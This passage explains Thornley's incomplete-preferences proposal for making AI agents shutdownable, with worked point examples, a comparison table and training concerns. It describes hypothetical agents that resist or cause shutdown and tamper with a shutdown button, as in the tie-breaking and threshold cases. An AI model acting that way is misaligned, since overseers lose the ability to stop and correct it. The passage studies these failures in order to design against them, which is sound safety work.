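Thornley has a practical reason for defending incomplete preferences. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a way to make an AI agent both useful and willing to let people shut it down, and did not find a satisfactory one. Thornley blames their assumption that the agent's preferences must be complete. Under his proposal, the agent has no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, but it prefers better results to worse ones when the shutdown time is the same.

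Suppose an agent will earn 5 points if it shuts down today and 8 if it shuts down next week. Making it exactly indifferent between these outcomes wouldn't reliably stop it from trying to influence when it shuts down. It would strictly prefer 9 points next week to 5 today, so raising next week's reward by one point would give it a reason to prevent today's shutdown. Raising today's reward to 6 instead would give it a reason to cause that shutdown.

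A threshold only increases the gain needed to make the agent prefer to keep running. With k = 10, the agent is indifferent between shutting down today with 5 points and shutting down next week with up to 15, but it would prefer to keep running for 16. It also can't tell 8 points from 15 when the shutdown time is the same, so it will often do poor work. Lowering the threshold makes the agent more useful, but a smaller gain is then enough to make it prefer to keep running.

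| Comparison | Threshold of 10 | Thornley's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points or 15, both next week | Indifferent | Prefers 15 |
| 5 points today or 8 next week | Indifferent | No preference |
| 5 points today or 16 next week | Prefers 16 | No preference |
| 5 points today or 1,000 next week | Prefers 1,000 | No preference |

In Koida's model, which lets the threshold depend on the direction of the comparison, the proposal requires an infinite threshold for changes in shutdown time and ideally a zero threshold for everything else. No inducement, however large, then makes the agent prefer to run longer.

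The agent also needs a way to compare plans that leave the shutdown time uncertain. One option is to have it compare them separately for each shutdown time. Suppose it can give up 2 points to make the shutdown button less likely to work. Tampering would leave it with 3 points instead of 5 if it shut down today, and 6 instead of 8 if it shut down next week. It would therefore strictly prefer to leave the button alone, even though tampering would make the later shutdown, and so the higher score, more likely.

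A real agent would probably also have an ordinary threshold, which creates a problem for the design. With a threshold of 1 point within each shutdown time, the agent would notice a loss of 2 points but not a loss of 0.5. It would have no strict preference against tampering that lost it only 0.5 points, and might tamper when breaking a tie. Designers would need to ensure that tampering loses the agent more points than its threshold at every possible shutdown time.

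More computation could lower this threshold without removing the agent's incomparability, but training might remove it. An agent that runs longer can finish more tasks, so rewarding it for the number it finishes, regardless of when it shuts down, may teach it to prefer running longer. Developers could avoid this by scoring each run only against others with the same shutdown time.
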